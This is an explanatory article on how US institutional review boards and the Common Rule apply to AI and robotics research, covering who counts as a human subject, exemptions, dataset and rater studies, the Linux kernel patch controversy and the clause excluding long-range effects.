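# Ethics review of AI and robotics research and human-subjects review by an IRB: where the boundary lies

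## What an IRB does and what it leaves out

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that examines research on human beings before it begins. In the United States, a study that needs review under the federal rules may not start without an IRB's approval. Many other countries have similar bodies, usually called research ethics committees. An IRB exists to protect the people who take part in studies. Its members ask what could happen to participants, whether their consent is informed, and whether the knowledge the researchers hope to gain justifies the risk.

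Much of the concern about research in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics is about harm to people who are not research subjects. A team can build software that recognizes people by the way they walk without harming any volunteers, and a government can later use it to track protesters. Some universities and funders now also review projects for such harms, but people disagree about whether IRBs or a separate body should do this.

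### How the boards arose

The prototype of modern codes for experiments on people came out of the Nuremberg trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, the pressure for a law came largely from the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, the federal Public Health Service followed several hundred poor black men in Alabama to observe the effects of untreated syphilis. An effective treatment became generally available partway through, but the researchers kept it from the men because curing them would have interrupted the project.

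Newspapers exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress passed the National Research Act. The Act created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on human subjects. It also required every institution that applied for Public Health Service money for such research to show that it had an IRB. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had required IRB review of the research it funded even before the Act, as it noted when issuing new regulations (HHS, 1981), and many institutions had their boards review studies regardless of who funded them.

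The commission, whose eleven members included physicians, lawyers and ethicists, published its principles in 1979 as the Belmont Report (full text in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*). The report sets out three principles, each with a practical requirement. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Researchers must therefore obtain informed consent, which the commission broke down into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Beneficence means doing no harm and making the benefits as large and the harms as small as possible, so somebody has to assess the risks and benefits of each study. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it governs the choice of subjects. The commission's example of injustice was Tuskegee, where researchers used disadvantaged rural black men to study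 a disease that was not confined to them.

The commission also divided the duty of beneficence in a way that still shapes the argument over AI research. It held that the investigators on a particular project and their institutions must think ahead about its benefits and risks. For research in general, it left the longer-term benefits and risks of new knowledge to "members of the larger society", and it named no committee to act on society's behalf. It did accept that a study's risks can reach subjects' families and society at large, though it thought that the risks and benefits to the immediate subject would normally carry special weight.

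### Members and powers

Federal agencies have since turned the principles into regulation. HHS and 15 other departments and agencies adopted a shared text in 1991, which is why it is called the Common Rule. The agencies overhauled it in 2017 and made further changes in 2018. Researchers have had to comply with the revised rule since January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

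*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an IRB to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must be concerned mainly with science and at least one mainly with nonscientific matters. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution and no immediate relative who has one. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but may not take part in the review. If the board lacks expertise that a project requires, as may well happen with a robotics project, it may invite a specialist, who advises but does not vote.

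The board can approve a study, demand changes to it or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. It may send someone to observe the consent process or the research itself. After approval, it can suspend or end a study that breaks its conditions or one in which subjects unexpectedly come to serious harm. A dean or university president may stop a study that the board has approved, but may not allow one to go ahead without the board's approval. The board's veto probably explains much of the IRB's appeal to people who want someone to check the wider effects of AI research.

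A board may veto a study only on limited grounds. To approve a study, the board must find that the risks to subjects are as low as sound design allows, and that they are reasonable given the benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge. It must also find that the selection of subjects is fair and the arrangements for consent are adequate. Where appropriate, the plan must provide for monitoring the data for safety and for protecting privacy. Vulnerable subjects, such as children or prisoners, need additional safeguards. Nearly all of these criteria concern the subjects. The importance of the knowledge is a wider consideration, but the board weighs it only as a benefit. Under the long-range effects clause, the board does not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge as risks.

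### Four questions in order

Researchers and IRB staff work through a series of questions, using flow charts such as HHS's *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* (2020), and a project can leave the process at several points before reaching the full board.

The first question is whether the activity is research. The Common Rule defines research as a "systematic investigation" designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A therapist who uses a robotic device solely to help one patient is practicing therapy. If the therapist tries the device on twenty patients to find out whether it works and plans to publish the results, the activity is research, even if all twenty benefit. The rule excludes some activities from the definition, including journalism, public health surveillance and authorized operations in support of national security.

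The next question is whether the research involves human subjects. Under the legal definition, a human subject is essentially a living person about whom the researcher gathers data, either by interacting with the person or by using private information that identifies them. A team that trains a drone's navigation system entirely in simulation has no human subjects, so the IRB has nothing to review, regardless of the drone's purpose.

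Research that does involve human subjects may still be exempt, meaning that most of the rule's requirements do not apply to it. There are eight categories. Two of them are especially useful to people who study computers and their users. One covers surveys, interviews, educational tests and the observation of public behavior. The other covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance, which must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive; playing an online game is one of the regulation's examples. In both categories the study must also meet at least one of three conditions:

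- the researchers record the data in such a way that nobody can readily identify the subjects;
- disclosure of the answers could not reasonably damage the subjects, for instance in their job prospects or their legal position;
- an IRB carries out a limited review of the protections for privacy and confidentiality.

Exemption depends only on the danger to participants. If a team interviewed a thousand adults about what changes their minds and recorded no identifying details, the interviews would very likely qualify, even if the team used the answers to build a propaganda tool.

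If the research is not exempt, how closely the IRB reviews it depends mainly on whether it involves more than minimal risk. A study is of minimal risk when the anticipated harm or discomfort is no greater, in probability or magnitude, than what people ordinarily meet "in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition does not settle whether this means a healthy person's daily life or the subject's own, which can make a difference when the subjects are ill or disabled. Minimal-risk studies of the kinds on a list that HHS publishes can go through expedited review, in which the chair or one or more experienced members can approve a study or ask for changes but cannot refuse it. Only the full board can refuse a study, at a meeting attended by a majority of its members, including at least one whose main concerns lie outside science. Approval at that meeting requires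 a majority of those present. The IRB normally reviews a study that needed the full board again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. It usually does not repeat the review of a study that qualified for expedited review.

### Which research the rule covers

The Common Rule applies only to human-subjects research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules of its own for clinical studies of the products it regulates, so a company that tests a new medical device may need an IRB even if it takes no federal money. A company that tests a chatbot or a household robot on volunteers at its own expense often falls outside both sets of rules.

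In 1979, HHS proposed that any institution receiving its money for human-subjects research be required to send all its nonexempt human-subjects research to an IRB, whoever funded it. Of the more than 500 people and organizations that commented on the rules, nearly 100 addressed this proposal, and most of those opposed it. Some called it an intrusion on academic freedom, and some argued that compulsory review before a study amounts to prior restraint, which the First Amendment forbids. The department's lawyers found no clear mandate for the requirement in the National Research Act, and HHS dropped it in 1981. In 2017, regulators also dropped a proposal to extend the Common Rule to clinical trials that no federal rule then covered, because, HHS wrote in the preamble to the revised rule, it "would benefit from further deliberation".

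Many institutions apply IRB review more widely than the law requires, including to privately funded studies. An academic roboticist therefore usually has to submit an experiment with volunteers to the IRB, while a start-up running the same experiment may not have to submit it to anyone.

The coverage could shrink again. According to HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the department is considering another revision of the Common Rule, which might expand the exemptions for certain low-risk research. The Congressional Research Service, however, has asked whether the rule gives people enough protection when researchers use their identifiable private information to develop AI. Neither idea would have an IRB consider how the finished system affects people other than those whom researchers study or whose data they use.

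### Topic-level review

Topic-level review here means review of a project's subject and likely uses, regardless of who takes part. The term is not standard; Stanford University, for instance, calls its version Ethics and Society Review. No general US law requires such review, but the terms of a grant or the submission rules of a conference may.

Ethics review of AI and robotics research involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether anyone should pursue a line of research at all, and the second is how to limit the consequences if the work goes ahead. For software that recognizes people by their walk, a reviewer asking the first question has to compare its benefits with the harm that would remain after every feasible precaution, and may conclude that the team should work on something else. A reviewer asking the second question takes the project as given and looks for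 changes to it. For example, the team might keep the trained model to itself or publish a way of defeating the software alongside it. These precautions will satisfy someone who worries about the wrong people getting the software, but not someone who thinks that nobody should have it, including the police. Many projects that are obviously worth doing still need precautions.

The running example is a robot arm that feeds people who cannot lift a spoon. A university laboratory wants volunteers to eat a meal using the arm while researchers measure how well it works and how the volunteers respond to it.

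The IRB will want to know whether the arm could hurt a volunteer. A topic-level reviewer might ask how mealtimes in nursing homes would change if the arm works well and managers buy it to save on staff. Both questions are reasonable, but answering one does very little to answer the other, because a safe experiment could still lead to lonelier meals for residents.

We could decide which reviewer should take a harm by who suffers it (a subject of the study or somebody else) or by where it comes from (doing the research or using its results). Both tests point to the same reviewer for the volunteer with a cut lip, and likewise for the nursing home resident who eats alone. They point to different reviewers if the arm hits a visitor to the laboratory, who is not a subject but is hurt by the research itself. They also differ if the arm sells well and a former volunteer loses a paid carer because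 of it, since that person was a subject but the harm came from using the results.

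## When someone in an AI or robotics study counts as a human subject

Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, the volunteer eating the meal is a human subject, but a visitor whom the robot arm hits is not. The definition is easy to apply to volunteers who sign a form at a laboratory, but harder when the person is a woman whose photograph is one of ten million in a training set, or a technician who steers a robot so that software can learn from the movements.

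### The definition, element by element

A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does at least one of two things:

- obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyzes them;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information or identifiable biological samples.

People can therefore become subjects through contact with researchers, or through their data alone, without ever hearing of the study.

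A human subject must be a living person, so a team that trains a speech model only on recordings of dead people has no human subjects, even if the families object. Simulated people do not count either, so a laboratory can have language models play the patients when it tests a care robot's conversations, without IRB review. A large collection of photographs from the web will show both living and dead people, and researchers who cannot tell them apart have to assume that many are alive.

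Interaction means communication or interpersonal contact between the investigator and the subject. Intervention covers physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and changes that researchers make to a person's surroundings for the study. An investigator who puts a robot somewhere to see what people do is therefore intervening, even if someone chatting with the robot is not exactly communicating with the investigator. If a team sends a delivery robot across a busy corridor and analyzes how each person steps aside, those people are probably subjects, although they never volunteered. A passer-by about whom the team gathers no information is not a subject.

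People whom researchers never meet count as human subjects only if the information about them is both private and identifiable. Information is private if it concerns behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording, or if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. Video from a robot vacuum cleaner inside a home is private, and it is identifiable if the team knows which household bought the machine. Video of a crowded street is generally not private, even if the faces are clear. Because identifiability depends on what the investigator can readily find out, the same scan can be identifiable at the hospital that made it but not at a laboratory that receives it without a name.

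The 2018 revision added the word "generates", which could matter a lot for AI. Suppose a clinic shares video of patients walking, with faces blurred and names removed, and a team uses gait-recognition software to identify them. The team received nothing identifiable, but it has generated identifiable private information, so the patients are now its human subjects.

### The dispute over "about whom"

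IRBs disagree most about the words "about whom" in the definition of a human subject. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that IRBs such as the one at Stanford, their own university, do not regard a project as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behavior. On this view, a team that trains a face detector on a million photographs is studying the detector, not the people in the photographs. In explaining why Stanford needed another kind of review, Bernstein and colleagues concluded that most AI research falls outside the IRB's remit. They noted that institutions could stretch the definition to cover more of it, but that few had done so.

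The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) gave HHS nonbinding advice. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) discusses a researcher who characterizes human faces using images scraped from websites, and asks whether the images are "about" the people they show if the researcher does not want to learn anything about any one of them. The committee pointed out that the same question applies to laboratory tests that researchers collect to establish the normal range of a measurement, since no individual result is of interest for its own sake. It argued that AI is new in that researchers can use or generate identifiable private information without any contact with the people concerned.

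SACHRP concluded that the regulation was never meant to require a separate question about whether identifiable private information is about the person it identifies, and that asking it would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions. In an earlier version from July 2022, which HHS also published, the committee said more bluntly that people whose identifiable private information is used in AI research "should be considered human subjects".

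The regulation's words "about whom" affect who counts as a subject when researchers get their information through contact with people. If a roboticist phones a factory manager to ask how many robots the plant owns, the information comes from the manager but is about the plant, and hardly anyone would call the manager a subject. The words make much less difference for identifiable private information, which is what SACHRP was discussing, because information that is private to a person and identifies that person is nearly always about that person.

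A bigger problem with the view that Bernstein and colleagues describe is that it classifies research by its topic, whereas the definition depends on whom the investigator obtains information about. A study whose only topic is an algorithm may still gather a great deal of information about people, just as a study of a new blood test gathers information about patients. SACHRP's position seems to fit the text of the definition better.

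The dispute makes little difference for scraped faces, because neither interpretation leads to a review of the project. Suppose a team downloads a million portraits from photo-sharing pages that anyone can view. An IRB that looks at the topic of the research will find no human subjects. An IRB that follows SACHRP will accept that the portraits are about people, but it must also ask whether they are private, and it will probably decide that pictures on open web pages are not. If some are private after all, the team can rely on an exemption for publicly available information.

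The two views give different results when the pictures are not publicly available. If a school gives a research team its identity-card photographs with names attached, the pupils are subjects on SACHRP's view, and no exemption obviously applies. On the other view, the pupils are not subjects because the team is studying only an algorithm.

### Exemptions for reused data and for harmless experiments

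Much AI research reuses data that somebody collected for another purpose. The Common Rule calls this secondary research and exempts it, without requiring consent, if any one of four things is true:

- the identifiable information is publicly available;
- the researchers record the information in such a way that nobody can readily identify the subjects, and they neither contact the subjects nor re-identify them;
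- the researchers use health information for purposes that the federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, already regulate;
- a federal agency, or someone working for it, uses information that the government gathered for purposes other than research, under certain federal privacy laws.

The exemption for public information can cover private information, odd as that seems when anyone can look it up. For example, therapy patients can reasonably expect their therapist's notes to stay confidential, but if a hacker posts the notes online, anyone can read them. Read literally, the exemption would let a team train a model on those notes. Many IRBs would surely object, but they would have to base their objection on something other than the exemption's wording.

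The exemption for benign behavioral interventions suits many experiments in which people try out software. It would normally cover a study in which adults agree to argue with a chatbot for ten minutes and then fill in a questionnaire, if the study meets one of the conditions on recording and disclosure. It fits robotics less well because researchers must collect their information through spoken or written responses or audiovisual recording. Read literally, this requirement excludes heart-rate monitors, motion-capture suits and the force sensors in a robot's gripper, so a harmless experiment can fail to qualify because of its instruments.

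Deception can also disqualify a study from the exemption. Roboticists often run experiments in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The exemption covers such a study only if participants agree beforehand to take part in research whose nature or purpose the researchers may conceal or misrepresent.

SACHRP's complaint was about reused data. The committee said that research on such data needs an IRB's review only if the data are not publicly available, the investigator can readily tell whose they are, and neither HIPAA nor the federal Privacy Act already protects them. Even then, the committee expected most projects to count as minimal risk and receive expedited review, and it thought the board would very likely waive consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, a board may waive consent when the research poses no more than minimal risk,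 the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. A project that trains a model on a million old records will often meet all three conditions.

As a result, much AI research is, in the committee's words, "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in the data. Regulators wrote the exemptions before large-scale data analysis was common. They assumed that removing names protects people, but a researcher who combines several datasets can often identify them again. They also assumed that people choose what they make public, but taking part in ordinary social life now requires sharing a good deal online. Patients have even less choice, because they must give information to get care. SACHRP wanted consent forms to warn people that removing identifiers no longer guarantees anonymity, but most people in AI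 datasets never see a consent form.

SACHRP also raised a more speculative worry that a model may infer private facts that people never disclosed, even if the researchers do not know who those people are. It asked whether such work creates "virtual subjects", on whom researchers can experiment without regulation even though the work does not differ meaningfully from research on identifiable data. The committee did not propose a new definition, but it asked HHS to consider whether identifiability is still a sensible criterion and to define public and private information more carefully.

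### Identifiability in 2026

The revised Common Rule requires the agencies that implement it to consult experts on re-identification and reexamine the meaning of "identifiable private information" within a year, and then at least every four years. They must also assess which analytic techniques generate such information and publish a list after inviting public comment. Even counting from January 2019, when researchers had to start complying with the revised rule, the first reexamination was due by January 2020 and the second by January 2024.

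SACHRP called the reexamination overdue in October 2022. Two years later, HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the rule, held a workshop. Its program book, *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), lists talks on identifiability and on key regulatory terms, but a workshop is for exchanging ideas and cannot change how the agencies interpret the rule. The Congressional Research Service's account, updated in April 2026, describes the duty to reexamine and mentions no result. The regulation still contained that duty, unchanged, in June 2026.

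The agencies have apparently published neither a new interpretation nor the list of techniques. OHRP's (2018) guidance on when research with coded data involves a human subject came out a year before researchers had to follow the revised rule. SACHRP can no longer press the agencies to act, because HHS terminated the committee at the end of March 2025 (OHRP, *SACHRP Committee*). IRBs must decide for themselves what an investigator can "readily" find out. Two careful boards could easily disagree about a clear photograph of a face, now that anyone can use a face-search tool.

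### People who train robots

Robots increasingly learn from recordings of people who steer them by remote control, perform tasks in front of cameras, or work alongside them. These people are usually paid staff, but the definition of a human subject makes no exception for employees. Even if they seem to be part of the research team, whether they count as subjects depends on what the researchers record.

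*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset for teaching robots to hand things over, keep out of people's way and follow pointing gestures. In each recording, one person works at a table opposite two robot arms while an operator in the same room steers the arms with the controllers of a virtual-reality headset. Five cameras film the scene, including one on the head of the person at the table. The team recorded 10,563 episodes, or 164 hours, with about ten people as the robot's partner.

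The partners clearly fit the definition. The researchers set up the situation and filmed them, and the robot is supposed to learn from their bodies and gestures. The team also varied the color of the partners' clothes and tested its robots on people of different builds. The operators are harder to classify. The cameras and sensors record their work mainly as the path of the robot's arms, so the information comes from the operators but is mostly about the robot, much as the factory manager's answer was about the plant. That would change if the researchers compared the operators' skill or measured how quickly they tired.

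The US rule almost certainly did not govern the project, which had Korean government funding, but it is a useful comparison. Song and colleagues treated the work as human-subjects research and held an internal ethics review before they began. The three reviewers were the principal investigator, a senior leader from outside the data-collection team, and a data-security reviewer. On a conference checklist, the team described this review as equivalent to IRB approval. A US board would have had more members, including one from outside the institution, and would have excluded the principal investigator.

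The safeguards were better than this might suggest. The partners had an emergency stop button and a 15-minute rest after every 45 minutes of work. They signed a consent form explaining that the recordings would be public and that nobody could recall copies once others had downloaded them. The team also blurred faces in the released version, though the consent form did not require it. Blurring took away very little of the recordings' scientific value. When the researchers retrained a robot on the blurred recordings, its success on each of six tasks changed by at most one trial in twenty.

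An outsider would probably have questioned consent most. The partners were full-time employees whom the institution had recruited to collect data. Song and colleagues guaranteed in writing that refusing would not affect anyone's employment or evaluation, but the partners' job was to appear in the recordings, and it is not obvious what work they would have had left if they refused. Staff could complain to the ethics reviewer, but the reviewer was a senior leader of the same organization.

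This first review mattered a great deal because it may be the only one. The dataset is now public under a license that allows anyone to reuse it. A US laboratory that trains a robot on it could argue that the recordings are exempt because they are publicly available, or that they identify nobody because the faces are blurred. SACHRP observed that in most AI research, the people who assemble a dataset are not the ones who later use it. If IRBs review only the assembly of the dataset, or no independent body reviews even that, later users rely on whatever the first team decided.

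### People who rate robot videos

People more commonly serve as raters. Many teams now build software that generates video of robots at work and ask people to judge whether the video looks right. For *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), a small internal panel compared short clips without knowing which system had made them. The raters were volunteers, though the team paid them at least the local minimum wage. The team stated that such "minimal-risk evaluation" did not require formal IRB review under the relevant institutional guidelines.

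*RoboEdit* (2026) treated its voluntary video-rating task as minimal risk and did not seek ethics review, though participants consented and could stop at any time. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) reports that its rating study followed institutional guidelines and collected no sensitive personal information.

These teams were probably right that no board needed to examine the studies closely. Two of them cited minimal risk as the reason, but under the US rule that alone does not free a study from review. A better argument is that the raters were not subjects. The panel for *RoboAlign-R1* preferred the team's videos in 59 to 67 percent of comparisons, depending on the rival system, which is a finding about the videos. If an IRB did count the raters as subjects, the study would very likely be exempt, because adults gave harmless answers that the team could record without names.

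The argument that raters are not human subjects fails when researchers study the raters themselves. If researchers ask whether nurses and engineers judge the same robot differently, they are gathering information about nurses and engineers. The argument also does not depend on how much harm raters face. People who label violent footage for a safety filter may suffer more than most volunteers in experiments, yet they may not be subjects, because their labels describe the footage.

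People outside a research team may never check its judgment about whether a study is exempt or involves human subjects. The Common Rule does not specify who makes that decision. Many universities reserve it for the IRB's office, but others leave more of it to researchers. *RoboAlign-R1* states that an appendix gives the raters' full instructions and describes how they consented, but the appendix contains neither.

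### The Linux kernel patches

The best-known dispute in computing over whether a study involved human subjects comes from security research. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip vulnerabilities into Linux, the open-source operating system. They used false names to email a few small patches to the volunteers and professionals who maintain its core, the kernel. Each patch appeared to fix a minor bug but was meant to introduce a more serious one. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits". They said they told the maintainers about the flaw as soon as anyone approved a patch, so that no bad code entered the kernel.

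Wu and Lu did not consult the IRB beforehand because they did not think they were doing research on people. They went to the board after the paper's abstract drew criticism that autumn, and it determined that the study was not human-subjects research. The researchers explained that they had studied the patching process rather than individuals' behavior and had collected no personal information. They also said they had obtained an "exempt" letter, but an exemption is a different decision, because exempt research does involve human subjects.

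The dispute continued after the board's decision. In April 2021 another Minnesota researcher submitted faulty patches, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, took them for a continuation of the experiment. The university's researchers denied this. Kroah-Hartman announced that kernel maintainers would stop accepting contributions from the university and began to remove earlier ones. The computer science department suspended the line of research, and within a week the researchers had apologized and withdrawn their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted. Developers then had to recheck more than 400 of the university's past contributions, most of which were sound.

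The researchers communicated with living people and analyzed their replies, so the board's decision that the maintainers were not subjects is right only if the information was not about them. The factory manager is a poor comparison, because the manager only reports on the plant, while Wu and Lu were finding out whether particular maintainers would miss a planted flaw. That is information about how well people do their work, even if the paper names nobody and reports only totals. The board's decision looks like the view that Bernstein and colleagues describe, with a patching process in place of an algorithm.

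If the board had counted the maintainers as subjects, the study could not have used the exemption for benign interventions, because the maintainers had not agreed to be deceived. The researchers would have needed the board's approval before sending any emails. They could have argued for a waiver of consent, since maintainers who expected bad patches would have looked out for them. A board might have accepted this and still required the researchers to get permission from the Linux kernel's leadership, which would have addressed the most serious part of the grievance. The board would have had less to say about the people whose computers run Linux, because they were not subjects under any interpretation.

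### A decision procedure

A researcher at a US institution that applies the Common Rule to all its studies can work through the following steps before collecting any data.

1. Ask whether the project is research. Some people argue that gathering data merely to train or test an algorithm is not. SACHRP accepted this only where the algorithm will never be applied beyond the original dataset. If the team hopes to use it on anyone else, go on.
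2. List the living people with whom the team will communicate, or whose surroundings it will change for the study. Anyone *about* whom the team will gather and use information is a subject. Someone who only supplies information about something else, such as a video or a machine, is probably not.
3. List the people whose existing data the team will use. They are subjects if the data are private and the team can readily tell whose they are, either now or after its own software has processed them. It does not matter that the paper will be about an algorithm.
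4. If both steps yield nobody, the study has no human subjects. Where the answer was close, ask the IRB's office to confirm it in writing.
5. If there are subjects, look for an exemption. For reused data, check whether the information is publicly available, or whether the team can record it without identifiers and promise not to re-identify anyone. For a short and harmless experiment, check that the participants are adults who agree in advance, that the means of recording qualify, and that they have accepted any deception. Let the IRB's office make the decision.
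6. If no exemption fits, submit the study to the IRB and wait for approval, even if the risk is minimal.

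## Harm from doing the research and harm from using its results

An IRB has to decide whether a study's risks are worth taking, and one sentence of the Common Rule limits which risks it may count. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an IRB should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The only example given is "the possible effects of the research on public policy".

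This long-range effects clause separates the harm of running a study from the harm of using its results. An IRB weighs the risk that the feeding arm will cut a volunteer's lip, but not the risk that meals will become lonelier if nursing homes buy the arm, even for a resident who volunteered in the study.

### The history of the clause

The commission that wrote the Belmont Report also examined how IRBs work, and in 1978 it recommended criteria for approving studies. HHS later adopted most of the criteria. An exception for long-range effects appeared only in the commission's explanatory comment, which the Federal Register (1978) printed with the criteria. The commission advised boards to consider only what may result from "the conduct of the research" and not to treat the effects of applying the knowledge as research risks, for instance when a study might influence "public policy affecting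 a segment of the population".

The commission did not want institutions to ignore such effects. It said they might bear on an institution's decision about whether it wanted the research done there, and that the IRB could advise the institution's leaders in such cases. An IRB would have ruled on the risks of conducting a study and could have advised on the wider consequences.

HHS adopted the exclusion when it proposed new regulations in 1979. More than a third of the roughly 500 commentators wrote about the requirements for review and approval, but only a few mentioned long-range effects. Some found the exclusion unclear and wanted it deleted, while others agreed with it. HHS (1981) kept it in the final rule and, to clarify it, advised boards to count only the risks and benefits of conducting the research, "and not the possible long-range effects of research on public policy". Neither the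 commission in its comment nor the department in its reply explained why boards should leave these effects out.

The regulation differs from the commission's comment in two ways. HHS left out the permission to advise the institution's leaders. It also dropped the word "conduct", so boards now consider the risks and benefits that may result "from the research". In a loose sense, a product built on a finding also results from the research, so excluding it depends more on the clause.

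The clause passed into the Common Rule unchanged in 1991. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991) summarizes the views of 66 commentators, and the only objection it records to the approval criteria is about whether to list economically or educationally disadvantaged people as vulnerable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same sentence in its own regulations, in the eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, because the FDA and HHS adopted identical approval criteria. The same limit therefore applies when a company tests an AI-guided surgical tool on patients at its own expense.

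When the agencies revised the Common Rule for 2018, they left the clause unchanged except for shortening "for example" to "e.g.", and the text was still the same in June 2026. HHS could still change it in the revision it is planning. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported in September that the department considers the current framework out of step with modern research and wants to redefine undue influence on vulnerable subjects. In late October, *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026) still described the revision as only planned, and said it would let more studies bypass the boards.

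By early December 2026 the department had apparently neither amended nor reinterpreted the clause. New exemptions would make the clause matter less, because a board does not weigh the risks and benefits of exempt research.

### What the clause excludes

On the narrowest reading, the clause excludes only effects on public policy. A board could then consider whether the police might misuse gait-recognition software, but not whether the study might lead to a new surveillance law. The best evidence for this reading is HHS's 1981 reply, which mentions only public policy. But the regulation refers generally to "applying knowledge", and "e.g." introduces an example rather than a limit. HHS also summarized its decision in the same document without mentioning public policy.

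A broader reading excludes every effect of applying the knowledge. This fits the wording better, although "long-range" ought to mean something. The exclusion probably covers even harm that follows quickly, because the commission contrasted conducting research with applying what it finds, which suggests that the source of the harm matters more than the delay. The argument against this is that in 1981 a finding usually took years to affect anyone outside the laboratory, whereas a team that posts a trained model online today may have thousands of users the same day, and harm to those users is arguably not long-range.

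Even if the clause excludes all such effects, it can be read as restricting only the decision to approve. On that reading, a board may not count the effects "as among those research risks" for which it is responsible, but its members may still discuss them informally, raise them with the researcher or write to the dean. The commission expressly allowed boards to give such advice, and HHS did not forbid it when it left that permission out of the regulation.

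The clause is best read as barring a board from refusing a study, or demanding changes to it, because of what others may do with the findings. Board members may still say what they think about those uses. Most IRBs probably take a more cautious view. SACHRP thought that most would read the clause as ruling out any protection against group harms from profiling or from the reinforcement of existing bias, though this was an experienced committee's judgment, not a survey result.

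The words just before the clause, which require a board to find the "risks to subjects" reasonable, matter at least as much. If HHS deleted the clause, a protester whom the police tracked with gait-recognition software would still not be a subject of the study that produced it, and the board would still have no clear ground for weighing the harm. The deletion would matter mainly when the harm falls on the subjects themselves, as with the volunteer who loses a carer.

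### Review by somebody else

The clause restricts only IRBs. The Common Rule, as published in the eCFR, still lets an institution's officials turn down research that its IRB has approved. When several commentators asked about the institution's role before the 1981 rule, HHS replied that no institution has to carry out or sponsor research against its will.

A university may therefore set up a second committee to examine how people might use its research, and give that committee a veto. It could appoint the same people to both committees, though they would have to make the two decisions separately. The Common Rule does not apply to research without human subjects, so the university does not need permission under it to review that research.

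SACHRP suggested that institutions take up at least part of this task by addressing group harms and privacy problems in AI research, possibly through the programs that run their IRBs. It saw this as part of their responsibility to the communities they serve. It also noted that many foreseeable harms reach far beyond one institution, and that if every university made its own rules, the resulting patchwork would favor people who were already well protected. The committee therefore recommended that HHS issue formal guidance on weighing benefits and harms to affected groups when HHS decides which AI projects to fund. HHS does not seem to have issued this guidance before it closed the committee.

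### The complaint that the rule is lopsided

Critics of the clause object less to the exclusion itself than to what remains. SACHRP observed that benefits and harms may both reach everyone, but that the regulations let a board consider only the benefits. Elisa Hurley made the same complaint in 2022 as executive director of Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research, an organization for people who oversee research, in PRIMR's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

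1. An IRB may approve a study only if the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge.
2. Knowledge is important largely because of what people can do with it. In judging its importance, a board therefore counts the benefits that society will get from applying it.
3. People can also do harm by applying the same knowledge.
4. The board may not count that harm.
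5. A comparison that includes the good effects of applying knowledge and leaves out the bad ones makes some studies look better than they are.
6. IRBs will therefore approve some studies that they would refuse if they counted both.

When reviewing the feeding arm, for example, a board can count as a benefit that thousands of people could one day eat without help, but it cannot count as a risk that residents would lose their company at meals. SACHRP thought that AI research benefits from this rule because its most important harms fall on groups rather than individuals.

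The committee found the same imbalance in the rules on consent. A consent form must describe foreseeable risks "to the subject", but it must describe benefits "to the subject or to others". The form will therefore mention that the arm may help disabled people, but it need not mention that the arm may put care workers out of a job. A board could arguably correct this without any change to the clause, because the revised Common Rule requires researchers to give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Someone asked to help train a robot might well want to know that an army is paying for it.

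Someone could reject the second premise by arguing that the importance of knowledge is a purely scientific matter. That argument may work for a study of how infants perceive faces, but it is much less convincing for assistive robotics, where grant applications usually begin by describing the people the robot will help.

A reader who commented on Hurley's follow-up post for PRIMR rejected the fourth premise instead. The reader argued that if a study will foreseeably lead to people going to prison or losing benefits, the board can subtract this harm from the importance of the knowledge, which may even be negative. The rule's wording permits this, because it only forbids boards from counting long-range effects as risks. But the board would still be counting the same harm under a different name, which is hardly what the commission intended.

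Correcting the lopsidedness in this way would also change few decisions if boards followed another piece of the commission's advice. In the comment printed in the Federal Register, the commission held that where a study poses no significant risk to subjects, a board should not stop it merely because the science seems of marginal importance. Most AI research that reaches an IRB poses very little risk to subjects, so a board that followed this advice would seldom refuse such a study, even if the board assigned no value to the knowledge gained. To make a real difference, boards would have to treat harm to society as a reason for refusal in its own right.

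### Prediction and politics

Defenders of the clause can say that nobody knows how people will use a finding in ten years. An IRB can estimate how often a robot arm will bump a volunteer, because engineers can test the arm, but it has no comparable way to estimate how the arm will affect employment in nursing homes.

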